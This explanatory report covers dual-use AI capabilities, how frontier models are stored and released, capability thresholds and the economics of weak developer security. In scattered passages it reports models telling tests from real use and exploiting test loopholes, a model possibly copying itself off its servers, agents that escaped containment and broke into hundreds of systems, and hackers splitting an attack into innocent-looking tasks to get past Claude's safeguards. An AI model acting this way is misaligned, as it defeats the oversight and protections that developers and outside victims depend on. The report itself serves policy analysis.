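# Dual-use AI capabilities and who pays when developers' security falls short

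## How frontier models are built, stored and released

A dual-use capability of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is an ability that substantially helps both legitimate work and efforts to cause serious harm. Skill at finding flaws in software is a common example, since it helps a program's owner repair them and an intruder exploit them. Such capabilities tend to appear first in frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. Only a few companies can afford to build them. If one of these companies guards its model badly, loses control of it during a test or releases it without enough care, much of the damage falls on people outside the company. Economists call this an externality, meaning a cost that falls on someone other than the person who made the decision and is not reflected in what the decision-maker pays or earns. Who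 should bear this cost is disputed, and the answer depends partly on how companies make these models and where they keep them.

### Weights, inference and fine-tuning

A frontier model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units and the connections between them. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. During training, a program sets the weights automatically. It feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the target and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence survey guided by more than 100 experts.

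In a study of how to protect model weights, the nonprofit research organisation RAND (2024) estimated that the file for a frontier model runs to terabytes. An alert security team could notice that much data leaving the developer's network, but it would fit on a few ordinary hard drives.

Inference means running a trained model. The model uses its weights to calculate an answer to a user's text, which it produces piece by piece, and the weights don't change. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training an existing model further on a much smaller set of examples, either to improve it at one kind of work or to alter how it responds. Developers use fine-tuning to make a model refuse dangerous requests, but anyone else who has the weights can use it to remove those refusals.

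### Why weights cost so much to make and so little to run

Frontier models cost far more to train than to run, according to RAND's figures from 2024. Training cost a reported $78 million for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that class cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, which are fragments of text averaging about three quarters of a word. At that rate, someone with a copy of the weights could generate the equivalent of a 100,000-word book for under 70 cents.

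RAND found that, besides the weights, a thief needs only enough computing power for inference and the model's architecture, which is the plan of how its layers fit together. The architecture is a far smaller secret than the weights, and a thief might work it out from them.

Both costs have since gone up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost $490 million. It multiplied 246 million hours of work on Nvidia's H100 chips by a rental price of about two dollars an hour. Epoch AI guessed the hours from vague company statements, so the true cost could be much higher or lower. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive training run costs roughly ten times what GPT-4's did, after adjusting for inflation.

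The nearest current figure for the cost of running a model is the price a developer charges for its use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, charged $125 per million tokens of output for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. At that price, the hypothetical book would cost about $17. That is some 25 times RAND's figure, though the price includes the seller's margin and Mythos Preview is a much more capable model. It is still tiny compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars that training costs.

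A stolen model file is worth more than the cost of its final training run, because the developer also paid for many earlier experiments to learn what works. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only about a tenth of it on the final runs of released models. The share was 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers. A thief who takes the weights benefits from all those experiments. A competitor who learns only which ideas worked benefits to a lesser degree, though Denain and Wu warn that three companies are too few to show how much followers save.

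Models are cheap to run only at small scale. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, according to its share prospectus (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts its third-quarter spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These totals combine training and serving customers, so they don't show the price of any one model, but they do show that serving millions of people is very expensive. A rival building a business on stolen weights would still have to find the chips to serve its customers, while a criminal group with a few targets would need very little computing power.

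### Dangerous abilities as by-products

Developers train models for general competence and mostly do not decide in advance which dangerous abilities a model will have, which makes it harder to take precautions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood.

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-known case. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) introduced it as a general-purpose model that was strong overall and "strikingly capable" at computer security. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train it on security tasks, and its skill at them came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. Coding and security skills overlap because a model repairing a program has to work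 out where the code does something its author didn't intend, and a security flaw is one such place.

Anthropic's testing showed that the model could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then join them into a complete attack. This ability worried the company's researchers most, according to Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Britain's state-run AI Security Institute reports continued improvement on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed system, and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps.

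Although the ability to attack software was a by-product, it was foreseeable. The institute had tracked such abilities since 2023 and reported that they were already improving fast. A developer can expect its next model to be better at attacking software than the last, but it has to measure how much better.

Developers can also try to prevent a dangerous ability from forming by removing dangerous material from the training data. This may work for specialised facts, such as how to handle a pathogen, but it is much less likely to work for a skill that overlaps almost entirely with ordinary programming. Developers therefore have to rely heavily on testing, but results before release do not reliably predict what a model can do in real use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has also become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes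 in tests. A test that finds a dangerous ability is therefore more informative than one that finds none.

### From training to release

Developers first pre-train a frontier model, running tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months to produce a "base model" with broad knowledge. They then post-train it with methods that include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs and penalises bad ones. Next, engineers connect the model to other software, such as filters, a web browser or tools for running code. With such tools and software that lets it plan and act over many steps, the model becomes an agent that can work towards a user's goal on its own.

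Once a developer saves the first copy of a model's weights, the danger to outsiders is that someone will steal them. This danger is arguably greatest before anyone outside the company has heard of the model. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary on models that companies keep internal, argues that a foreign government has to steal the newest internal model if it wants to match the leading developers rather than trail them by some months.

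Testing brings a different hazard. To find out whether an agent can break into a network, testers have to give it tools and tell it to try. If the practice network can reach the internet or is set up wrongly, the agent may act on a real system whose owner never agreed to take part.

Next, the developer's own staff start to use the model. Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to employees on 24 February 2026, after a new 24-hour period of tests and six weeks before the public heard of the model. *Section 4a*, an online summary of Anthropic's documentation, reports that the tests found no sign that the model pursued harmful goals of its own, but missed its most concerning behaviours, which came to light later. In a risk report, Anthropic described heavy internal use of the model for coding, generating data and other work by agents. The report analysed the danger that a model with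 wide access to an organisation's systems might tamper with them, for example by altering the results of safety research.

Staff use can go on for a long time because, as AI Frontiers points out, a model that speeds up a company's research is worth more if competitors do not have it. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers had recently been doubling about every month. Outsiders see almost none of this activity, but a mistake in it can affect them.

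A developer has two main ways to let other people use its model. One is to host the model on servers that the developer controls or supervises. Customers reach a hosted model over the internet, through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests. They receive answers but have no access to the weights. However, the servers often belong to another company. Forlini lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX among Anthropic's suppliers of computing power, and a model cannot run in a data centre without a copy of its weights there. A commercial model also has to be online all the time, so the developer cannot keep its weights only in offline storage.

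Hosting lets the developer choose its customers. Anthropic decided against making Mythos Preview generally available because of the jump in its capabilities, and offered it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work under the name Project Glasswing. In mid-2026, Anthropic released its next model in two configurations. The general public got Claude Fable 5, which has safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while a small number of trusted partners got Claude Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted.

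Customers with hosted access to a model can harm outsiders by getting past its safeguards or by using harmless-looking answers to do harm. Stricter filters reduce that risk but inconvenience legitimate users. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for the later Fable 5.1, which was stronger at cybersecurity, and accepted that its filters would continue to block some harmless requests.

A model's answers can also be used to copy its abilities. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have produced highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of distilling Claude using more than 13 million exchanges, as Denain and Wu recount. Distillation cannot directly advance the frontier because it needs an existing teacher, but it spreads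 the teacher's abilities to companies that didn't pay for the research and may not copy the precautions.

Instead of hosting a model, a developer can publish its weights. Anyone can then download this open-weight model, run it on their own machines and fine-tune it, which greatly benefits researchers and companies with small budgets. However, the developer cannot see what people do with the copies. It also cannot recall them if the model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, whereas it can take a hosted model offline within hours.

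### Security, safeguards and containment

Security, safeguards and containment are different things, though discussions of AI risk often use the words interchangeably. Security protects the model from people, especially those who would steal its weights. Safeguards limit what users can get from the model, through trained refusals, filters and account monitoring. Containment limits what the model itself can reach, for instance by disconnecting a test machine from the internet or giving an agent few permissions.

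Safeguards against misuse, security of the weights and containment of agents can fail separately. A customer who gets a hosted model to produce an attack plan has defeated the safeguards but has not stolen the weights. An agent that leaves its test network and gets into a stranger's server has broken containment without help from a thief or a customer. A developer's good record on one of the three is therefore poor evidence about the other two.

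A failure in security or containment can weaken other protections. A thief who copies the weights avoids the filters and account monitoring, which run on the developer's servers, and can remove the trained refusals by fine-tuning. The difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would hardly matter to such a thief. Weak containment can also undermine security. AI Frontiers raises the possibility that a model with access to its own weights and the internet could copy itself to an outside server. Publishing the weights removes the need to secure them and leaves containment to whoever runs a copy. The only safeguards that remain are the trained refusals, which the new holder can remove.

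### Capability in December 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic held back a model because of its cyber abilities and gave access to only a few partners. Since the middle of the year it has sold models with strong cyber abilities to the general public, relying on safeguards to prevent the most dangerous uses. In October Epoch AI ranked Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model at cybersecurity and put it at the level the leading closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. If that lag holds, a developer that discovers a dangerous cyber ability in its own model has little more than half a year before people can download a comparable model from another developer.

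## What makes a capability dual-use or safety-critical

The term "dual-use" is much older than AI. Export officials apply it to goods, biologists apply it to research, and in 2023 the US government began to apply it to whole AI models. A rule about "dual-use AI" could therefore reach very different sets of developers depending on which of these meanings its drafters intended.

### Goods, research and models

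In export control, a dual-use item is one with both civilian and military uses. *Double-edged tech*, a briefing from the European think tank CFG, takes this definition from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement that 42 countries recognise. Night-vision equipment, for example, is used by both wildlife film-makers and soldiers. Because the definition depends on military use rather than the scale of possible harm, it includes many items that could never cause a disaster. It does not obviously cover serious non-military harm, such as a criminal gang shutting down a hospital's computers. According to CFG, the arrangement also leaves out software that is "generally available to the public". On a plain reading, that would exempt open-weight models, which are the hardest to control.

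In the life sciences, dual-use concerns cover knowledge as well as goods. In 2010, the World Health Organization used the phrase "dual use research of concern" for research meant to do good that someone could easily misapply. CFG notes that American rules on pathogen research consider possible damage to public health, crops, animals and the environment as well as to national security. This meaning covers harm by anyone and includes published methods, even if no physical item crosses a border. However, it applies to research projects, and the policy the White House issued in May 2024 covered only certain federally funded work on biological agents and toxins. It would not have reached a company training a model with its own money.

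President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 introduced the term "dual-use foundation model" for a broadly trained, widely applicable model with at least tens of billions of parameters and "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security", the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

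Deception is an unusual item on that list because the danger comes from the model itself rather than from someone using it. The order's definition also covered models that someone could "easily" modify to become dangerous, so a developer could not avoid it just by training a model to refuse. But the definition left out small, specialised models. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (2026) describes models trained on biological data instead of ordinary text. One that designs antibodies against influenza could also help someone make a virus better at infecting cells. The European Union's AI Act does not use the word "dual-use".

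The order's definition proved hard to apply. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drafted guidance on preventing misuse of dual-use foundation models but didn't specify which models those were. Schuett, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford made this a main criticism in their response, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. They estimated that at least 180 published models met the definition's criteria for size and training method, or about 120 excluding narrow models. Whether the definition covered these models then depended on whether they posed a "serious risk". The researchers thought that few if any models of the time did, but expected others to disagree and some companies to be overcautious.

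NIST was asked to give clear examples of which models count as dual-use. For example, any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations might count, while a model that handles only images might not. A computing threshold is easy to check, but it is only a rough guide to ability because distillation can produce capable models with less computation.

Many of these difficulties ease if the term describes a single capability rather than a whole model. Size and funding then no longer matter, and a developer can restrict one capability while selling the rest of the model, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. Applying the term still requires deciding how much the capability must help attackers and how serious the harm must be.

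### Safety-critical capabilities

Engineers call a system, such as an aircraft's flight controls, safety-critical if its failure could kill or injure people or do grave damage. People who write about AI use the term less consistently. Some keep the engineers' meaning, while others include abilities that are dangerous only if someone misuses them. A definition that covers both meanings would include any ability whose misuse, theft or malfunction could seriously harm people or vital systems.

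A driverless car's ability to recognise people, vehicles and signs is safety-critical because a mistake can kill a pedestrian. It is hardly dual-use, since a thief who copied the software would gain little power to do serious harm. Armies do use AI to detect targets, though, so an export official might still call the underlying technology dual-use. The ability to find software flaws is both dual-use and safety-critical, because an intruder can misuse it and an AI agent that has it can attack the wrong computer by mistake.

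Safety-critical and dual-use capabilities need different precautions. A car becomes safer when its perception becomes more accurate, but a model that gets better at finding flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, so its developer also has to control who can use it.

### A drug-discovery program in reverse

The best-known demonstration of a dual-use capability in AI came from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company in Raleigh, North Carolina, that uses machine learning to look for new medicines and had never thought of its work as dangerous. Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited the company to tell a conference how such technology could be misused. Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and Ekins published the result in 2022. In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins, the company's chief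 executive, reproduces the article and recounts what followed.

The company's program, MegaSyn, invents molecules and scores them with models that predict their effects. Normally a molecule gains points for acting on the intended target in the body and loses points for predicted toxicity, so the search moves towards effective drugs with low toxicity. For the exercise, the researchers made predicted toxicity earn points too. They trained the program on mostly drug-like molecules from a public database and steered it towards a known type of chemical weapon.

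In less than six hours on the company's server, the program produced 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' chosen threshold. The researchers recognised some as known chemical warfare agents by comparing their structures with public databases. Many others were new, and the researchers were surprised that the models predicted some of these would be more toxic than any publicly known agent.

Nobody made any of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (2026), a review of computational drug design, concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect such a program, but not that the new molecules were as toxic as predicted. von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the prospect of AI-designed chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre", given how many chemical weapons already exist. This is a strong objection, because an attacker who can't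 make a known agent gains little from a list of new ones. The researchers replied, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), that many companies make molecules to order and face few checks. A new molecule might be easier to order than a notorious one, but the experiment did not test that.

MegaSyn fits some of the definitions better than others. It only designs molecules, so it would have fallen outside the executive order, but it clearly counts as research that someone could misapply. Its capability is dual-use in structure, because a chemist has to predict toxicity to avoid it, and a poisoner can use the same prediction. No one has yet proven that it would give a poisoner substantial help. Better security at frontier developers would not have prevented the experiment, because Ekins and colleagues built on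 methods similar to freely available software.

The researchers withheld technical details, and Spiez Laboratory approved the article before they submitted it. The journal's editor and reviewers then removed more details. Ekins later said that publishing the article had drawn attention to the problem, but he also asked whether they should have published it at all.

### Mathematics and persuasion

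General mathematical skill is harder to classify. Encryption relies on problems that are difficult to solve, so a strong enough mathematician can threaten it. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack on a proposed standard for digital signatures. Almost any technical crime uses some mathematics, but people also use it to design bridges, forecast the weather and improve encryption.

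*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. The experiments compared AI models with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world-championship debaters. The experts were offered cash prizes of up to £1,000. In the first two experiments, AI moved opinions by about 14 percentage points compared with a control conversation. The debaters moved them six points less.

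The advantage came largely from speed and volume. The models wrote nearly 300 words per message and replied within a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, debaters who had received extra coaching could match it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

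In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence over the control group, and professional fundraisers raised it by seven pence. Raising money for charity is an obviously legitimate use of persuasion, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap AI advocacy could help small charities compete with richer rivals. The same technology could equally strengthen governments and companies that already have a lot of influence.

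It is less clear how serious the harm could be. In the opinion experiments, the effect of AI fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the effect on donations disappeared. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a chatbot that covertly argued against people's opinions on a universal basic income. Over eight weeks, the chatbot had about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation. A chatbot can also only persuade people who agree to talk to it for some time, as the paid volunteers in these studies did.

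Companies disagree about whether persuasion belongs among the dangers they track. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the safety frameworks of Google DeepMind and Nvidia cover manipulation, while those of OpenAI and Anthropic do not. Restricting frontier models might not do much to limit AI persuasion. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) reports that developers can fine-tune very small, widely available models to be as persuasive as the largest, based on research with nearly 77,000 British participants.

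If mathematics, writing and persuasion all count as dual-use, the category covers most of what people buy a general-purpose model for and no longer distinguishes one frontier model from another. It is more useful when it specifies a task, a type of user and a baseline. For example, every frontier model is good at biology, but far fewer enable a novice to make a known biological weapon that the novice could not have made with a search engine, and researchers can test for this.

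### Uplift

Uplift is the ability a person gains from a model beyond what other available tools provide. The most direct way to measure it is a controlled trial. Researchers give two similar groups the same task, let only one group use the model, and compare how many people in each group succeed. For dangerous subjects, they use a harmless task that needs similar skills.

The result depends on what the comparison group may use. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which METR quotes, compares the model with tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's compares it with a world without generative AI. A fixed baseline stops standards from slipping. If every developer compared its model only with its competitors' latest ones, each could truthfully report a small increase while the total help available to attackers kept growing. But a fixed baseline can exaggerate what one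 company's caution would achieve, since an attacker may be able to get the same help elsewhere.

*General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2026), a review, summarises evaluations of GPT-4 and Claude 4 Opus for biological threats. The information was already accessible, but the models helped with troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people usually learn at the bench. This is a reason to doubt that a model is harmless just because its answers are already on the internet.

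Laboratory trials with people are slow, so developers rely heavily on written tests instead. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for a model released in September, describes a test with 322 questions about virus experiments that have gone wrong. Astra scored 56%, compared with 22% for the average expert. OpenAI set its warning mark at 31%, roughly the score that only the top fifth of experts reach.

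Astra passed the mark on three of four such tests, but one pass depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. The model scored 63% on a test of tacit knowledge, below the mark of 80%, but it had refused many questions. Its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer. That assumption is cautious, since the model may or may not have known the answers to the questions it refused. OpenAI treated the model as having reached its "High" threshold for biology, while noting that laboratory trials might change the conclusion.

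Such tests can also understate what a model can do. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound, because better prompts, more time or further training might bring out abilities that its testers missed. Two of the four tests may also have become too easy to show differences between strong models. For more advanced abilities, such as designing new pathogens, there is often no human score to compare with. OpenAI used a survey of 14 outside experts to help set several comparison scores for these abilities, and acknowledges that choosing them was difficult.

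### Capability thresholds and estimates of risk

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, or what it can help someone do. An estimate of risk describes how likely harm is and how bad it would be. For one kind of attack, the extra harm to expect from a model each year is roughly:

number of attempts × (success rate with the model − success rate without it) × harm per success

An uplift trial can measure only how much a model changes the success rate, and only among volunteers. Suppose a trial finds that a model raises the success rate from 2% to 6%. If ten groups a year attempt the attack, the model adds 0.4 successes a year. If one group attempts it per decade, the model adds 0.004 a year. The added risk differs a hundredfold even though the capability is the same. Nobody has good data on how many people will try.

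Partly for this reason, capability thresholds are easier to use. Schuett and colleagues advised NIST against basing release decisions on whether estimated risk exceeds a maximum acceptable level, and recommended that its guidance include capability thresholds. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which METR quotes, requires companies to define levels of danger by capability and lets them add risk estimates. That seems a reasonable compromise, because a capability threshold alone doesn't reflect whether software owners are repairing flaws faster or the number of attackers is growing, and both affect how much protection outsiders need.

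### The classification of Astra

OpenAI's safety framework has two main thresholds. A High capability significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, and a Critical capability could create a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, vital systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

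On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that Astra, a model then still in development, had done well enough in early tests that the company could no longer rule out that it had reached this threshold. Earlier models had reached only High.

After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold, the first that OpenAI had placed there. Astra had a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had memorised some of them in training. In one case it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then used a different published flaw from memory. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported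 flaws in the process. In separate tests led by experts, it broke through the defences of a browser and an operating system.

OpenAI released Astra two days later and limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company acknowledged that this would also stop some businesses and public agencies from using the model to repair their own systems.

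The same model reached only High in biology and chemistry, and did not reach High in the ability to improve AI. The thresholds use different scales, so the ratings can't be compared to find the model's strongest skill. But they show that a developer can separate a general-purpose model's dangerous abilities and restrict one more tightly than another.

The ratings are less useful to outsiders. A commentary from the Michael Dukakis Institute in September 2026 praised OpenAI's openness but pointed out that the company had written the scale and applied it to its own model, so nobody outside could say whether "Critical" matched any other developer's threshold. An outside firm, Irregular, tested Astra, but OpenAI chose the classification. The definition also uses the word "many" without giving a number, which leaves room for judgement. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face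 breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework, so a future model with the same rating may not have the same abilities.

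## Why a developer bears only part of the cost of weak security

The textbook example of an externality is a factory that empties waste into a river. The owner pays for labour and fuel but not for the fish that die downstream, and so pollutes more than if he had to compensate the fishermen. Externalities can also be benefits. A beekeeper's bees pollinate the neighbour's orchard, but the neighbour doesn't pay for this, so the beekeeper keeps fewer hives than would be best for the two of them together.

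Writers on computer security sometimes use "externality" more loosely. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, applies "negative externalities" to any damage an AI agent does outside the model itself, such as trying to delete all of its user's messages. In that example, the harm falls on the user, who chose to use the agent. The economic argument about frontier models concerns people who made no such choice, for example patients at a hospital whose computers a criminal shuts down using a stolen model.

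In theory, the hospital could pay the developer to be more careful. The economist Ronald Coase argued in "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960) that private bargains can deal with externalities if they are cheap enough to arrange. This bargain would be hard to arrange because the possible victims of a stolen model number in the millions, don't know in advance which of them will be harmed, and would each prefer to let the others pay.

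### Incentives in computer security

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, applied this reasoning to computer security in "Why Information Security is Hard" (2001). He argued that bad incentives explain insecure systems at least as well as bad technology does. One example was cash machine fraud. In the United States, a bank had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless it could prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. The European banks grew careless and suffered waves of fraud, although they spent more on security than the American banks.

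Anderson also pointed out that a computer owner might pay $100 for software that protects their files but would hardly pay a dollar to stop intruders using the machine to attack Amazon. Both cases apply to a frontier developer, because weak security can expose its trade secrets and can also give someone a tool for attacking strangers.

### A model of security spending

In "The Economics of Information Security Investment" (2002), Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland worked out how much a company should spend on security. They treated security like any other investment, so a company should keep spending as long as another dollar reduces its expected loss by more than a dollar.

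A simple version of their model needs four quantities. The company spends s on security. If it spends nothing beyond ordinary precautions, the probability of theft is v. A theft costs it L. The last quantity, k, measures how expensive security is: each additional k dollars cuts the remaining risk by about 63%. The probability of theft is then

p(s) = v · e<sup>−s/k</sup>

For any fixed v, this curve belongs to one of the two families that Gordon and Loeb studied. The company wants to minimise its total expected cost, which is

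s + p(s) · L

Another dollar of spending costs a dollar and reduces the expected loss by p(s) · L/k. The company should stop when these are equal, which happens when the risk has fallen to k/L. Solving for s gives its best level of spending:

s* = k · ln(vL/k)

If vL is smaller than k, even the first dollar saves less than a dollar, and the company does best to spend nothing extra.

As an invented example, suppose v is 0.2, k is $100 million, and a theft would cost the developer $5 billion and everyone else $100 billion. The developer would do best to spend about $230 million, which leaves a 2% risk of theft. Someone who cared about all $105 billion of losses would spend about $535 million and reduce the risk to just under 0.1%. The expected loss to others would fall from $2 billion to about $95 million.

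The developer has no selfish reason to make that change. It would spend $305 million more to reduce its own expected loss from $100 million to $5 million, which would leave it about $210 million worse off, even though outsiders would be $1.9 billion better off.

The difference between the two budgets equals k times the natural logarithm of the total loss divided by the developer's own loss. Because of the logarithm, the best budget for society changes little with the estimated loss from a theft, which is helpful because nobody can estimate that loss to within a factor of ten. If the loss to others were $1 trillion instead of $100 billion, the best budget would rise from $535 million to about $760 million.

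Gordon and Loeb are best known for showing that, under their curves, a company should never spend more than about 37% of the loss it would expect without extra protection. In 2015, with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou, they added losses to outsiders and found that these justify extra spending of at most 37% of the expected outside loss. In the invented example, this ceiling is over $7 billion, far above the $305 million that the calculation supports, so the rule is little help.

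The model also treats the thief as a fixed hazard, like fire, but a foreign intelligence service that encounters stronger security may try another way in or steal from a less careful competitor. If it steals from the competitor, the first developer has protected itself but done little for anyone else. The model also assumes that companies spend money well, which the European banks Anderson described did not.

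The argument that developers underinvest in security depends on three disputed premises: a developer's choices affect how much harm occurs, most of the harm falls on others, and nobody will make the developer pay for it.

### Do the developer's choices change the harm?

In October 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to an attack. In a pre-mortem, analysts imagine that a disaster has already happened and work backwards to its causes. The paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions and two hypothetical scenarios.

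In *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), Stephen Casper explains the findings of a study he co-wrote. The study counts an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, thresholds similar to those in some frontier AI laws. Casper expects the first such attack to involve either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards. The study concludes that the outcome will depend largely on choices companies and governments are making now.

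These are forecasts about an event that has not happened. They also concern safeguards and publication more than theft, so they are stronger evidence for the importance of release decisions than for the importance of guarding weights. Terrorists have historically preferred cheap and reliable tools to sophisticated ones, which is some reason to doubt that they will quickly adopt frontier models. The evidence for failures of containment is more direct. According to Pazzanese, AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had failed to keep under control broke into hundreds of computer systems in 2026, including some government systems.

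Rescorla, an internet-security engineer, doubts that developers can do much about deliberate misuse. People can already download versions of popular open-weight models with the trained refusals removed. Even perfect safeguards on hosted models would therefore only force a well-funded attacker to use an open model, pay for the computing power and accept results slightly behind the frontier. Rescorla concludes that policy must focus on limiting the damage from misuse.

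This objection reduces the harm attributable to a particular theft, because only the loss beyond what attackers could cause with models they already have counts. If that extra loss were $5 billion in the invented example instead of $100 billion, the best budget for society would be about $300 million, not far above the developer's choice of $230 million.

Stealing a developer's weights still does some harm when open models are available. A lag of a few months between those models and the developer's matters if software owners use that time to repair their systems, and not every attacker is well funded. The open models that Rescorla describes weaken the case against a developer whose weights are stolen, but they are available because other developers chose to publish them.

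### How much of the loss falls on others?

Developers have strong reasons of their own to protect their weights. Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic and now directs the nonprofit Palisade Research, acknowledged in his talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024) that weights are extremely valuable property and that most people at these companies don't want bad things to happen.

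A thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so the developer's loss depends on what the thief does next. A rival that sells access to the copy takes customers from the developer, while a criminal group that uses it to hack hospitals may do far more damage without taking any. The same security measures keep out both, so a developer guarding against competitors also gives outsiders some protection. But the developer will choose its level of security based on the value of its business, which may be much less than the harm a thief could do.

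A reputation for carelessness could cost a developer more than the theft itself. If such costs raised the developer's own loss in the example from $5 billion to $20 billion, it would choose to spend about $370 million on security, and the expected loss to others would fall from $2 billion to $500 million without any new law. But this requires the public to learn of the theft and customers to care about it. Customers can't easily inspect a developer's security, and those who only want a good coding assistant may not mind much that someone else has a copy.

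A disaster could also lead to new regulation. A commentary in Breaking Defense (2026), a military-affairs publication, warned AI companies that a major AI-enabled terrorist attack would make "unpredictable, heavy-handed regulations" more likely. It mentioned direct regulation of safety filters, compulsory data collection and limits on distributing models. Developers would bear these costs themselves, which gives them a reason to prevent such an attack. But new rules would probably apply to the whole industry, so the careless developer would share the cost with its careful competitors.

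### Will anyone make the developer pay?

Courts, customers and regulators can hold a developer responsible only for thefts they know about. Ladish says that most attacks by states are never discovered. His evidence is that most targets listed in leaked US National Security Agency records do not appear among publicly disclosed attacks. In 2024 he expected that states had already stolen model weights, though he thought the models of the time were too weak for this to be catastrophic.

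The policy researcher Miles Brundage, who is optimistic about security, acknowledges in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that if a company is hacked and the public never finds out, users and national security may suffer while the company faces no direct consequences.

A developer can detect misuse of a hosted model more easily because the requests pass through its servers. *AI Safety is a Market Failure*, a commentary from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, discusses how Anthropic caught hackers using Claude for a large attack. The hackers had divided the work into small, innocent-looking tasks and hidden the overall purpose from the model. At its peak, the attack made thousands of requests, often several per second.

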